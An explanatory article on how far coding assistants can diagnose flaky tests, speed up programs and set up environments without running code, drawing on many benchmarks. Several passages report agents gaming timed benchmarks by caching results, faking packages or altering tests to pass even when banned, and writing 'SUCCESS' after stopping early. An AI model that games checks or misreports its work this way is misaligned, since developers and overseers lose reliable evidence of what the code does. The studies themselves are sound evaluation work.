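A recording of a failure lets someone see it again without hundreds of runs. Unlike logs and traces, though, a recording is useful mainly when someone replays it in a debugger, which is a form of execution. That person can then pass the relevant values to the assistant. A recording can't fully test a fix, because the changed program may do something the original never did. Recording also slows the program down, can capture customers' data and has to be on when the failure happens.

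Some flaky tests can be diagnosed from their code and logs without running them. Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 flaky tests of complete web applications, each of which had passed and failed on the same version of the code. Using the test code and logs, one researcher identified the cause in 36 cases, or 42%. In one case, the log contained the address `ws://localhost:undefined/`, which showed that the program had started without a port number. The share that can be diagnosed from text may be higher, since the researcher didn't systematically search the rest of each project's code.

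### Repairs that an assistant can make on sight

Many flaky tests contain a mistake that an experienced reader will recognise, and the standard repairs don't require measuring how often the test fails. An assistant can replace a fixed two-second sleep with code that waits for the job to finish. It can also sort a list before comparing it, give the test a fixed date, or use a fixed random seed.

Reading the code and documentation can provide better evidence than running the test. If a database's documentation doesn't guarantee the order of query results, a test that relies on that order is wrong even if it passes 10,000 times. Adding `ORDER BY` to the query, with enough columns to break any ties, guarantees the order.

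This kind of mistake is common in tests that models write. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Mistral-Large extend the test suites of four database systems. They found that 115 of the new tests were flaky, and 72 of those relied on an order that the database didn't guarantee. All 72 were for one system, DuckDB, so the proportion could be very different elsewhere. The researchers ran each test only 30 times, which gives about a 26% chance of catching a test that fails 1% of the time.

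Models also copy flaky code from the examples they see. When researchers added a check that failed at random half the time to existing SAP HANA tests, 69% of GPT-4o's new tests included it. An assistant could avoid many of these problems by reviewing its own tests for known flaky patterns before anyone runs them.

Of the 197 fixes that Uber's developers accepted, 102 (52%) dealt with unordered collections, differing timestamps or dependence on the current time, which suggests how far this approach could go. These causes are generally visible in the source, although finding them sometimes meant following a long chain of calls.

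Fixing a timing problem just by reading the code works less well when the test has no wait at all, because no line looks suspicious. Lengthening a sleep from two seconds to five is also a guess about how slow the machine can get. And sometimes the test fails because of a real bug in the product. If a test of the teapot shop occasionally finds two sales, making the test process one order at a time would stop the failures but leave the bug in place for customers.

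## Can a program be made faster without measuring it?

Without measuring a program, an assistant can sometimes make it faster by removing needless work, which is often visible in the source. Telling whether the change makes a noticeable difference is much harder without timing the program.

### Waste that a reader can see

Suppose a shop's program finds duplicate orders by comparing each order with all the earlier ones. With 10,000 orders it makes about 50 million comparisons, and with 20,000 it makes about 200 million. A Python set can find an item without going through all the others, so using one reduces the work to a single lookup per order. An assistant only needs to read the loop to make this change.

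Repeated database queries are another common example. A page that lists 200 orders and fetches each customer's name separately sends 201 queries. At five milliseconds each, they take about a second, while one combined query might take a few milliseconds. The query is usually visible inside the loop, although some libraries hide it behind what looks like a simple attribute access, such as `order.customer`.

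Other causes of slowness depend on the machine or the workload. Two loops can add up the same table of numbers, one by rows and the other by columns, and one may run several times faster. Processors fetch neighbouring values together into a small, fast memory called a cache, which helps the loop that reads values in the order they are stored. The size of the difference depends on the table and the processor. One line of Python may also start a long calculation in a compiled library whose C code isn't in the project, so the slowness may not be visible in the project's own code. Saving results for reuse helps only if users often repeat the same requests.

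### Profiling and Amdahl's law

A profiler measures how much time a running program spends in each function. Some profilers record every call, which slows the program down. A sampling profiler interrupts the program at regular intervals and records which function is running. If a function appears in 600 of 1,000 samples, it took about 60% of the time.

These shares limit how much any one change can achieve. If a function takes a fraction *p* of the run time and becomes *s* times faster, Amdahl's law gives the speedup of the whole program:

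Speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose the shop's nightly report takes 100 seconds, including 5 for the duplicate check and 60 for database queries. Removing the check entirely leaves 95 seconds, while making the queries three times faster leaves 60:

Remove the check: 1 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 1.05

Speed up the queries: 1 / (0.4 + 0.6 / 3) ≈ 1.67

An assistant reading the code might well choose to optimize the duplicate check, because its loop looks much worse than the queries. The loop is wasteful, but fixing it would barely make the report faster.

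Each part's share of the running time also changes with the workload. With ten times as many orders, the duplicate check would take 500 seconds. If the time for everything else grew in proportion to the orders, the rest of the program would take 950 seconds, and the check's share would rise from 5% to about 34%. An assistant can tell from the code that the loop's running time grows with the square of the number of orders, but it needs a measurement to know how long the loop takes today.

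### Scoring agents against experts

Two benchmarks test whether agents can match speedups that developers achieved in real projects. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 498 optimisations from nine Python libraries, including pandas and NumPy. It includes only pull requests that did not change the tests and whose speedup was more than twice the standard deviation of the measurements.

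Unit tests rarely show whether code is slow, so the researchers wrote a script with a slow workload for each task. This took nearly 200 hours, according to OpenHands (2026). The agent receives the old code and the script, and has to make the script run faster without breaking the project's tests. Its score is its speedup divided by the expert's. If the expert made the script run five times faster and the agent made it run 1.2 times faster, the agent scores 0.24.

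*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) draws 102 tasks from the histories of 10 projects. An attempt succeeds if the code stays correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speedup. The performance tests are hidden, so a patch that is fast only on the example script can fail. The agent's instructions, reproduced in Epoch AI's *GSO*, are to time the script, edit the code, rebuild the project and run the script again.

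Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on SWE-fficiency, at 0.225, in Ma and colleagues' results, which cover models up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It beat the expert on 43% of tasks and made the program faster without beating the expert on another 47%, so the score doesn't mean that it typically achieved a quarter of the expert's speedup.

The overall score is a harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the lowest scores. If an agent scores 1.0 on nine tasks and 0.05 on the tenth, its harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 20) ≈ 0.34. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that the ten worst tasks carried 58.5% to 82.8% of the weight in the scores they examined.

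Scores have risen since, but few are public. As of June 2026, LLM Stats' *SWE-fficiency* lists one result, 0.348 for MiniMax M3, which MiniMax reported itself. On GSO, Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to the benchmark's winter 2025 update.

Chen, Sun and colleagues also looked at ten public submissions for each of 450 tasks from the two benchmarks. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 85.3% of the tasks. This count is generous, because a developer with ten patches would have to time them to know which to keep.

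All these agents could run code, but they often worked on the wrong part of it. Ma and colleagues found that over 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. The agents also tended to settle for the first measurable improvement. When they fell short of the expert, they typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions, although the limit was 100.

### What a profiler adds

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PerfAgent*, tested whether better run-time information would help. Their system works as follows:

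1. A sampling profiler runs the slow script for ten seconds, checking 100 times a second which functions are active.
2. The system discards samples from the script's set-up and groups the rest by function. A language model writes a short summary.
3. The agent reads the summary, edits the code and submits a patch.
4. The system rebuilds the project and runs the tests that the patch affects. If the build or a test fails, the agent receives the errors.
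5. If everything passes, the system times and profiles the new version, then asks the agent to improve it further.

The agent gets up to five attempts, and the system keeps the fastest correct patch. The researchers also tested versions that left out the profiles, the tests or both. The table shows the share of tasks on which GPT-5.1 matched the expert without cheating. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks.

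| Agent | GSO | SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Codex | 17.7% | 39% |
| Loop with timings only | 29.4% | 46% |
| Loop with timings and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Loop with timings and profiles | 34.4% | 57% |
| Loop with all three | 39.2% | 74% |

Giving the agent profiles as well as timings raised its score by 5 points on GSO and 11 on SWE-fficiency-Lite. The gains were about 19 and 28 points when the agent also had test results. Deng and colleagues explain that profiles lead the agent to attempt more ambitious changes, and the tests catch the bugs those changes introduce. The 5-point gain on GSO amounts to only five tasks and could easily be chance. Chance may also explain some of the odd drop when the agent received tests without profiles.

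One GSO task involved replacing text in NumPy arrays. About 80% of the run time was spent creating a separate object for each element inside NumPy's C code. Python's built-in profiler, cProfile, can't measure this time separately because it records only Python functions. The agent's first two patches added shortcuts and reached speedups of 1.40 and 2.36. The new profiles still showed time spent creating objects, so the agent wrote a dedicated C routine, which raised the speedup to 5.56. Removing a repeated length calculation raised it to 5.87. OpenHands had stopped after its first shortcut.

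More attempts alone don't explain PerfAgent's gain on GSO. When the researchers ran OpenHands five times per task and used the hidden tests to pick the best patch, it scored 26.5% on GSO and 68% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. PerfAgent beat both scores at less than half the cost, although its lead on SWE-fficiency-Lite was only six points.

Every version of the agent in the experiment could run code, so the results don't show what happens when an agent can't. They do show that a good profile helps an agent much more than permission to use a profiler. An agent that was told how to profile the code and left to decide when to do so scored 16.7% on GSO and 44% on SWE-fficiency-Lite. PerfAgent's summaries are ordinary text, so a person could give similar ones to a write-only assistant, although the assistant would need a new summary after each substantial change to the code.

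A profile is also less useful to a model that can't act on it. PerfAgent raised the GSO score of Kimi K2, an open model, only from 3.9% to 5.9%. Hajizadeh and Jana (2026) point out in *EffiPair* that profiling shows where code is inefficient but gives little guidance on how to change it.

### Optimising with and without execution

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a suggestion-only assistant with a coding agent on performance work. Its 102 tasks come from pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, three Python data libraries. In one setting, the model received the files an expert had changed and wrote a patch in a single reply. In the other, an agent explored the repository and could run commands for up to 50 steps.

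The table shows how often each model's patches passed the tests and changed the run time by a detectable amount, with the average speedup on those tasks. A speedup below 1 means the program became slower.

| Model | Single reply | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% of tasks, 0.69× | 14.7% of tasks, 1.18× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% of tasks, 6.67× | 14.7% of tasks, 25.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 12.7% of tasks, 1.27× | 17.6% of tasks, 1.29× |

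The agents may have done better for reasons other than execution. They could also search the whole repository, and they didn't have to write their edits in the strict format that the single replies required. When a text search chose the files for Sonnet instead, its single replies produced detectable changes on 12.7% of tasks, nearly as many as the agent did. Both settings fell far short of the experts' own patches, which produced detectable changes on 93.1% of tasks, with an average speedup of 15.48.

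*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) describes a more direct comparison on a narrower problem. A language model suggested ways to reorganise loops, and a compiler applied them. The best of five runs achieved a 28% higher speedup when the model received feedback after each suggestion than when it received none. The feedback included whether each change was valid as well as how fast the code ran, so timing explains only part of the gain. The model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also old.

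None of these experiments compares the same agent with and without code execution on a whole repository, as Lin and colleagues did for bug fixes. There seems to be no published estimate of how much performance work a company would lose by adopting an assistant that can write code but not run it. The small losses Lin and colleagues found on bug fixes are a poor guide, because a developer can often recognise a correct fix by reading it but can't determine a program's run time that way.

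### Noise, inputs and machines

One run before a change and one run after it may not be enough either. Timings vary because other programs compete for the processor and because the contents of its caches differ. This variation is called measurement noise. Suppose individual timings vary with a standard deviation of 5%, and a patch makes the program 2% faster. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

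5% × √(2 / n)

A 2% gain equals two standard errors when *n* is 50. Even then, the measured gain would be smaller than that about half the time. A 20% gain would probably stand out after one run of each version. An assistant that can't run code is at less of a disadvantage when the likely gain is large, because a person can check the result quickly.

Sarıkayak and colleagues repeat each measurement in several new containers and ignore changes smaller than twice the noise. They also test each patch on 2 to 24 workloads. One of Sonnet's patches to xarray made the largest workloads about 100 times faster but helped much less on small ones, so testing it on a single input would have been misleading.

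A real improvement on one machine can disappear on another. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran the experts' patches on four types of cloud machine, three times each. The patches were faster than the original code in every run for 470 of 498 SWE-fficiency tasks and 91 of 102 GSO tasks. On a third benchmark, SWE-Perf, they were faster in every run for only 48 of 140 tasks. The median change on SWE-Perf was 0.03%, while results for the same patch typically varied by about 1.4 percentage points.

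### Speedups that only work on the benchmark

Agents can also cheat on timed benchmarks. Some benchmarks run the same workload repeatedly and average the times. An agent can store the first answer and return it on later runs, which greatly lowers the average time without making the calculation any faster.

When Deng and colleagues gave an agent only timings, it appeared to match the expert on 62% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks, but the figure fell to 44% once they excluded patches that cheated. Of the 18 excluded patches, 14 stored results or kept other information between runs. When the researchers timed only the first run, the number of cheating patches fell to 3. Shetty and Jain (2025) estimate that 18% of recent models' attempts on GSO exploited the benchmark and still passed its correctness tests.

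*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven combinations of model and agent program on 12 deliberately slow C projects. The claimed speedups reached 492.8-fold, but inspection showed that several agents had worked out how the benchmark checked the program and tailored the code to those checks. To prevent this kind of shortcut, the researchers added a rule that a dictionary must return values the program has stored, instead of working them out from the keys.

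After the researchers reran the affected tasks under stricter rules, the results they kept ranged from no improvement to a 13.1-fold speedup. They ran each combination only once per task, on one Windows computer, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the false speedups were far too large for noise to explain. The researchers found these by reading the code and the record of the agents' actions, so someone still needs to read the patch even when the timings are fast.

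### What a write-only assistant can contribute

An assistant that can't run code can still remove visible waste, such as the duplicate check, and explain which inputs should benefit. It can also prepare several versions of a slow function for a person to time. If someone supplies a profile, it can start with the functions that take the most time and use Amdahl's law to rule out changes that wouldn't speed up the program much.

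A model can also write the benchmark script, but the script may miss the slow case. Ma and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write workloads for their tasks. Even with the expert's patch and the relevant files in view, 47% of the workloads it wrote showed no significant speedup from that patch. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, but a developer should still check that a new script is slow for the same reason as the real program before using it to choose between patches.

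Many real performance changes come without published measurements. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. In each group, about four-fifths gave some evidence that the change worked, but only roughly 42% reported a performance figure. Some of the others may have had measurements that nobody wrote down. Agents relied more on reasoning from the source and less on benchmarks than people did. Projects merged 54.4% of the agents' changes and 73.3% of the people's.

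## Can an environment be set up without running commands or downloading packages?

The agents in the bug-fixing and optimisation experiments started on machines where the project already ran. Developers often have to set a project up themselves, for example when they join a team, replace a laptop or try an unfamiliar library. An assistant can write the set-up commands after reading the project's files, but someone has to run them and download the packages. On difficult projects the first attempt usually fails, and the error message often contains information the assistant lacked.

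### Setting up the sales report

Suppose a developer copies the shop's sales-report project to a new computer. There are six things to get right:

1. **Language version.** A file called `pyproject.toml` asks for Python 3.11 or later. It doesn't show whether every dependency also works with a Python version that came out last month.
2. **Dependencies.** The same file lists pandas, a charting library and psycopg2, which connects Python to PostgreSQL databases. The list may be incomplete, because a developer can install a package by hand and forget to record it. Searching the code for `import` lines finds most omissions, although the names can differ. For example, `import yaml` needs a package called PyYAML.
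3. **Version conflicts.** The charting library needs a NumPy version below 2, and another package needs 2 or later. The project's files don't mention this, because each package publishes its own requirements on the package index. Finding a set of versions that satisfies every requirement is called dependency resolution. Ten packages with 20 releases each have about 10 trillion combinations, so developers leave the search to the installer.
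4. **System libraries.** To build psycopg2 from source, the computer needs PostgreSQL's C files, which Python's installer doesn't supply. The package's documentation explains this, but only a command on the computer shows whether the files are there.
5. **Configuration.** The program reads the database's address from a setting called `DATABASE_URL`. An assistant can find the name of the setting in the code, but usually not its value.
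6. **Test command.** The CI configuration often contains the exact command, and it is more trustworthy than the README because a server runs it on every change. Whether the tests pass on this computer is a run-time fact.

*ENVBENCH* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways GPT-4o-mini wrote a set-up script for the Python library tablib. The library's README has no installation instructions, but its `pyproject.toml` requires Python 3.9 or later and lists several optional groups of packages. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the script in a single reply, the script finished without an error but left out the optional packages. When it first explored the repository for relevant files, it chose Python 3.8, which is too old, and the script crashed. When it worked as an agent that could run commands, it chose a suitable version and installed everything.

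The deciding facts were all in `pyproject.toml`, so a write-only assistant could have got this one right. Many other repositories are less well documented.

### Three ways to write a set-up script

Eliseeva and colleagues ran the same comparison on 329 Python repositories and 665 in Java or Kotlin, which both run on the Java virtual machine (JVM). They counted a Python set-up as successful if the script finished and pyright, a static checker, found no missing imports in the project. They counted a JVM set-up as successful if the project then compiled. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in March 2025.

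| How the model wrote the script | Python: script finished / set-up succeeded | JVM: script finished / set-up succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| In one reply, from a fixed selection of files | 47.4% / 5.5% | 18.8% / 8.6% |
| In one reply, after choosing which files to read | 50.8% / 4.9% | 33.8% / 1.4% |
| As an agent running commands in a shell | 94.2% / 6.7% | 82.3% / 29.5% |

Running commands more than tripled the success rate on JVM projects. On Python projects it added only four successes among 329, which could easily be chance. Letting the model choose which files to read didn't help with either kind of project. The fixed selection of files already included the README and the main configuration files, and Eliseeva and colleagues suspect that the prompts used when the model chose for itself steered it towards documentation, which is often poor in less popular projects.

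The scripts written without being tested most often crashed because they used tools the machine didn't have. An agent that sees "command not found" can install the tool or use another one. The agent's scripts were also much shorter, with about 10 lines for a Python project compared with 57 in the single reply. A model that can't check the machine may add commands for situations that never arise, and any of them can fail.

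These success rates are lower than a developer would see in practice, because the researchers had removed the easy projects, which a fixed script could set up without a language model. The script looks for standard configuration files and runs the usual install command. It worked for 62 of 391 Python projects and 309 of 977 JVM projects. If a team ran that script first and used GPT-4o only when it failed, the single-reply method would bring the total to about 20% of the Python projects and 38% of the JVM ones. The interactive agent would bring it to about 21% and 52%.

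The Python measure is also strict, since one missing import in an optional feature counts as a failure. Two experienced developers wrote scripts for 30 of the Python projects. All 30 scripts ran to completion, but only 20 passed. Some of the failed projects depended on obsolete packages or loaded code in ways that pyright couldn't resolve. Scripts from the best model-based method passed on 3 of the same 30 projects.

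### Training a model to write better scripts

Training should fix the problem if its main cause is lack of practice. In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on a home computer, to write a Python set-up script in one reply. They first trained it to imitate 2,500 scripts written by a larger model, all of which had run without errors. They then trained it on scripts it wrote itself, using GPT-4.1 to predict whether each script would finish and how many imports would be missing.

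On average, the trained model, PIPer, set up 19 of the 329 Python repositories (5.8%), up from 2.6 before training. GPT-4o also set up 19, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, set up 25 (7.6%). PIPer had trained on some of these repositories, but it did about as well on 96 that the researchers had held back, setting up 5.4% of them.

With five attempts per repository, PIPer produced at least one working script for 27 repositories and GPT-5 for 43. Someone would have to run all five scripts to find one that worked, and probably restore a clean machine between runs.

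A second set of 420 Python repositories gives a clearer idea of what execution adds. A setup counts as successful if pytest, a testing tool, can load all the tests, without running them. PIPer managed this for 103 repositories (24.5%) in five attempts. Repo2Run, the agent built for that benchmark, runs commands and undoes the ones that fail. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) reports that it reached 86.0%. The models and starting machines differed, so the gap isn't purely due to execution, but training a model to write better setup scripts hasn't closed it.

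Kovrigin and colleagues also examined 40 of GPT-4o's single-reply scripts. Two worked, 16 crashed and 22 finished but left imports unresolved. In 10 of the 40 repositories, the configuration files omitted packages that the project's code used. Nine scripts skipped an optional group of packages that developers need, such as test tools. A write-only assistant could find many of these omissions by searching the source, so its scripts could still improve without execution. It would be less able to catch conflicting versions, which made three of the scripts crash.

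### Installations that finish and software that works

Newer agents do much better when they can run commands. In *SETUPX*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems in May 2026 on 100 Python repositories from the same pool. Their own agent, SetupX, saves a snapshot of the container before trying a risky fix and can return to any earlier snapshot, because a failed installation may already have replaced packages that other parts of the project need. It also looks up notes on how it solved similar problems in other repositories.

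| System, all using Qwen3.5-Plus | Repositories set up |
|---|---|
| SetupX with notes | 92% |
| SetupX without notes | 82% |
| Claude Code | 73% |
| ExecutionAgent, a specialised set-up agent | 59% |

Replacing Qwen3.5-Plus with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost about ten times as much, left SetupX's score at 92%. At this level, the agent's method seems to matter more than the strength of the model. Zhou and colleagues designed both SetupX and the test used to evaluate it, and a language model did the judging, so other researchers should confirm the size of the lead.

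Zhou and colleagues judged set-ups more strictly than EnvBench did. One model looked for faults by importing packages, running tests and trying commands from the README, and another checked each alleged fault. Under this process, the pass rates of three specialised tools were 23 to 52 percentage points lower than the success rates the tools reported. For EnvBench's method, 90% of repositories passed the static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the packages were imported. The 90% is hard to reconcile with EnvBench's original success rate of under 7%, though a newer model and easier repositories may explain part of the difference.

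A static check can confirm that a package is on the disk, but not that it will load. Loading may fail because a system library is missing or the package was compiled for another version of NumPy. Incomplete or invalid installation was the most common type of failure for each of SetupX, Claude Code and Repo2Run.

*DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) is a harder test, with 51 tasks based on software from published research. For each task, agents got the paper, its code and a nearly empty cloud computer, with full use of a shell and the network. An attempt succeeded if a short version of one of the paper's experiments then ran correctly, but the agents couldn't see this final check. Every task was possible, since the researchers had a working set-up script for each one.

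GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 47.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 27.5%. GPT-5.4-Mini, the weakest of the five models, succeeded on 7.8%. Of the 181 failures, 102 happened because the agent stopped by itself before running out of time or steps, and in 60 of those it had written "SUCCESS" in its report.

One task involved AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own package and tested it successfully on a toy model. The paper's experiment also needed the `huggingface_hub` package, which the toy model never used, so the experiment crashed on its first import. Permission to run code helped only to the extent that the agent chose the right code to run. A developer testing an assistant's script is likewise better off running the feature they need, because a successful import doesn't show that the feature works.

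Success rates for environment set-up vary too much between studies for a single figure to be representative. *RepoLaunch* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents failed to build a working environment 65% of the time, while *RAT* (2026) claims to surpass human experts on a benchmark of more than 2,500 repositories. The choice of projects and the strictness of the final check can affect the success rate as much as the agent does.

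### Downloading packages and reading documentation

Set-up can use the network to download packages and to read documentation, and a company can treat the two separately. Downloading a package brings in someone else's code, and some packages run code during installation. Reading documentation brings in only text, though a web page can contain instructions that mislead an assistant. A developer can instead copy the relevant paragraph into the request, which isn't possible with a compiled library.

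An assistant needs current documentation because its knowledge of libraries stops when its training ends. It may call a function that a later release removed, or miss a new default such as the one in pandas 3 that dropped the empty day from the sales report. The newest documentation can also mislead it if the project uses an older release. Reading the installed library's source code avoids both problems without using the network.

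Downloads are harder to replace, but a team can do most of them in advance.

| Preparation | What the assistant no longer needs | What it may still need |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | To choose compatible versions | The packages themselves and any system libraries |
| Local mirror, a copy of a package index inside the company | The public internet for packages on the mirror | A connection to the mirror, and any package it lacks |
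| Folder of downloaded packages | Any network connection to install them | Packages built for another operating system or Python version |
| Prebuilt container | To install packages or system libraries | A new container when the dependencies change |

With a prebuilt container, an agent at the "run code offline" level can do most work on an existing project, except adding or upgrading dependencies. The agent can write a new package's name in `pyproject.toml`, but most lock files also contain a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents of each downloaded file. The agent can't calculate the checksum without the file, so someone with access to a package index has to run the tool that updates the lock file.

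Lock files also go out of date. In the sample of 40 scripts, two failed because the project's lock file no longer matched its list of dependencies.

### Version drift

Without a lock file, the same instructions can install different software each month. This is called version drift. Suppose a project has 30 dependencies with no upper limit on their versions, and each has a 2% chance per year of a release that breaks the project. If the releases are independent, the chance that at least one breaks it within a year is

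1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

After three years it is about 84%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how a project can stop installing even though nobody has changed it.

In DeployBench, 5 of the 10 tasks based on research software from 2011 to 2018 needed repairs to work with modern tools, compared with 3 of the other 41. One of the five was SILT, a storage system from 2011 that used features since removed from a library for parallel programming. GPT-5.4-Mini replaced some of the old names, then stopped and reported that the set-up was only partly done. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that recreated the missing features, changed eight other files and got the program to run. An assistant could write such a file without running anything, but it would need a list of the missing features, which the compiler provides.

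Agents can also cause drift. Zhou and colleagues describe Repo2Run trying to set up fhempy, a smart-home program whose locked dependencies conflicted. After several failed attempts, the agent bypassed the lock file and installed the packages directly, which brought in different versions and caused more errors.

Drift also affects benchmarks. *EnvPilot* (2026) ties each of its 112 set-up tasks to one exact revision of a project, because results would otherwise change as the project does. This keeps the project's code the same, but the versions of its dependencies can still change if there is no lock file.

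### When a package is out of reach

An agent that can run code but can't download a package may create a fake one. Matter built four small repositories, each needing a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. For instance, one package was on a private server that required a password. The right response was to report the problem.

With Qwen3.5-Plus, SetupX got the tests to pass in all 16 runs that had no rule against faking. It could do this only by writing a substitute package or changing the tests. When the prompt explicitly banned faking, it still faked a pass in 15 of 24 runs. Matter then built a simpler agent with a direct rule against faking and a clear way to stop and report a problem. Neither of the two models tested with it faked anything in 16 runs.

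The samples are small, and the repositories were purpose-built. But a company that blocks downloads creates this situation whenever its mirror lacks a package, so its agents need an easy way to request it. An assistant that can only write code has less reason to fake a package, because it doesn't see failing tests.

### Package names that don't exist

Models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. An attacker can register such a name and wait for developers to install it, which is known as slopsquatting.

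Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in their answers didn't exist at the time, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. Every model made up a larger share of package names for Python than for JavaScript. *PackMonitor* (2026) quotes a figure of 19.7%, but it comes from a study of models released in 2023 and 2024, where commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. Most of the improvement since then has therefore been in open models.

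The models in these tests answered general questions and had no repository to read. The rate is probably lower when a project already lists its dependencies. Only one of the 40 set-up scripts that Kovrigin and colleagues examined tried to install a package that didn't exist.

Attackers have registered few of the invented package names so far. Churilov found that about 1% of the names became real packages within six months, though at least 23 of the names had previously belonged to malware that the package indexes removed. All five models invented the same 104 names, so one malicious package could reach users of several assistants.

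Trying to install a suspicious package is a bad way to check it. The installation fails harmlessly if the name doesn't exist, but if an attacker owns the name, it succeeds and may run the attacker's code. Looking the name up on the package index is safer, but a package can exist and still be the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names suggested by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, Python's main index. Churilov's rates leave out names already taken, so they understate how often a model recommends the wrong package.

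A mirror that holds only approved packages protects against invented package names, because they fail to install even if an attacker has registered them elsewhere. If the assistant can only suggest commands, the developer has to check the package, ideally by finding it through the library's official website before copying the install command.

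## What if the right code depends on data or live services outside the repository?

A project can install cleanly and pass its tests, then give wrong results because of what is in the company's database or how another company's servers respond. The repository usually contains only descriptions of the data and services, such as a schema that lists a database's tables, columns and column types. An assistant can write a lot of correct code from these descriptions, but it will make mistakes wherever the real data or service differs from them.

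### A date column with two formats

Suppose the shop keeps its 2025 sales in a database table, and the schema declares the column `sold_on` as text. The shop's website writes the day first, so 3 December is `03/12/2025`. A till from an American supplier writes the month first, so the same date is `12/03/2025`. A developer asks for the total sales in December. The assistant sees day-first dates in the project's tests and writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases:

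`SELECT SUM(amount) FROM sales WHERE substr(sold_on, 4, 2) = '12'`

The query adds up the rows whose fourth and fifth characters are "12". Suppose the website and the till each take £100 a day. In the website's rows, those two characters are the month, so the query correctly finds £3,100 for December. In the till's rows, they are the day, so it picks up the 12th of every month, or £1,200. It returns £4,300 instead of £6,200. The query fits the schema, the database raises no error and the total looks plausible.

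Looking at some rows would probably reveal the problem, because `12/25/2025` can't be a day-first date. On 221 days of the year, the till's dates can only be read month-first. On another 132 days, they are valid in either order but mean different dates. Nobody can tell from `03/12/2025` alone whether the sale was in March or December, so the fix also needs a column that records where each sale took place, or a person who knows.

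An assistant that sees only the schema can still treat dates stored as text as a warning sign. It can ask about the format, or add a check that stops the program when a month is greater than 12. With that check, the first run on real data would fail visibly instead of returning a wrong total.

### Do sample values help a model write queries?

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a database query. BIRD, a widely used benchmark for it, counts a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used 1,534 BIRD questions in *SIRIUS-SQL* to test how much a model needs to know about the database. Each row of the table adds something to the row above.

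| What the model saw | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| The full schema | 69.8% | 70.9% |
| Plus example values related to the question | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Plus descriptions of columns and values | 71.1% | 71.3% |
| Plus ranges of values | 71.0% | 70.7% |

With example values, one model gave 25 more correct answers and the other gave 10 more. These gains are too small to rely on. *SQL-Zero* (2026) treats differences below about two points as inconclusive because an audit found many errors in the reference answers of common text-to-SQL benchmarks.

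The experiment probably understates the value of seeing data, since every version of the system also ran its queries on the database. The system wrote up to 32 queries per question, repaired the ones that failed and chose among the results. An error message can reveal a wrong column name, and an empty result often means that a filter uses a value the data doesn't contain. For example, one of BIRD's databases has a `frequency` column with Czech entries such as `POPLATEK MESICNE`. A search for "monthly" in that column returns nothing, which is a strong hint to look at the actual values.

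*MaskSQL* (Abedini, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that comes closer to testing a suggestion-only assistant. GPT-4.1 received each question and the schema, but no rows from the database, and wrote a query that was not run until the final check. It answered 75.7% of 300 difficult BIRD questions correctly, so the schema is often enough, even for a model from early 2025.

Databases in large companies may be harder. On Spider 2.0-Snow, a benchmark modelled on business databases, the system in *Text-to-SQL as Dual-State Reasoning* (2025) scored 35.3%. It scored 31.8% without a module that appears to rely on exploratory queries. Removing other parts, such as the one that selects relevant tables and columns, lowered the score more.

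### When the result is a number

A developer who asks for a query can run it later, but when a manager asks what the shop sold in December, someone has to run code or do the arithmetic to get the figure.

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models calculate answers from tables, such as the average fare per mile of a set of taxi rides. The model either answered in text or could run Python for up to five steps. The prompt contained the whole table in both cases, so the comparison measures the benefit of running code, not of seeing more data. The researchers also added faults to copies of the tables, including inconsistent formats and contradictions, such as a ride that ends before it starts.

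| Table | GPT-4.1, without / with execution | o4-mini, without / with execution | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without / with execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0% / 98.1% | 83.0% / 100% | 71.7% / 84.9% |
| Inconsistent formats | 28.3% / 73.6% | 73.6% / 79.2% | 56.6% / 73.6% |
| Contradictory entries | 12.5% / 30.4% | 32.1% / 41.1% | 42.9% / 44.6% |

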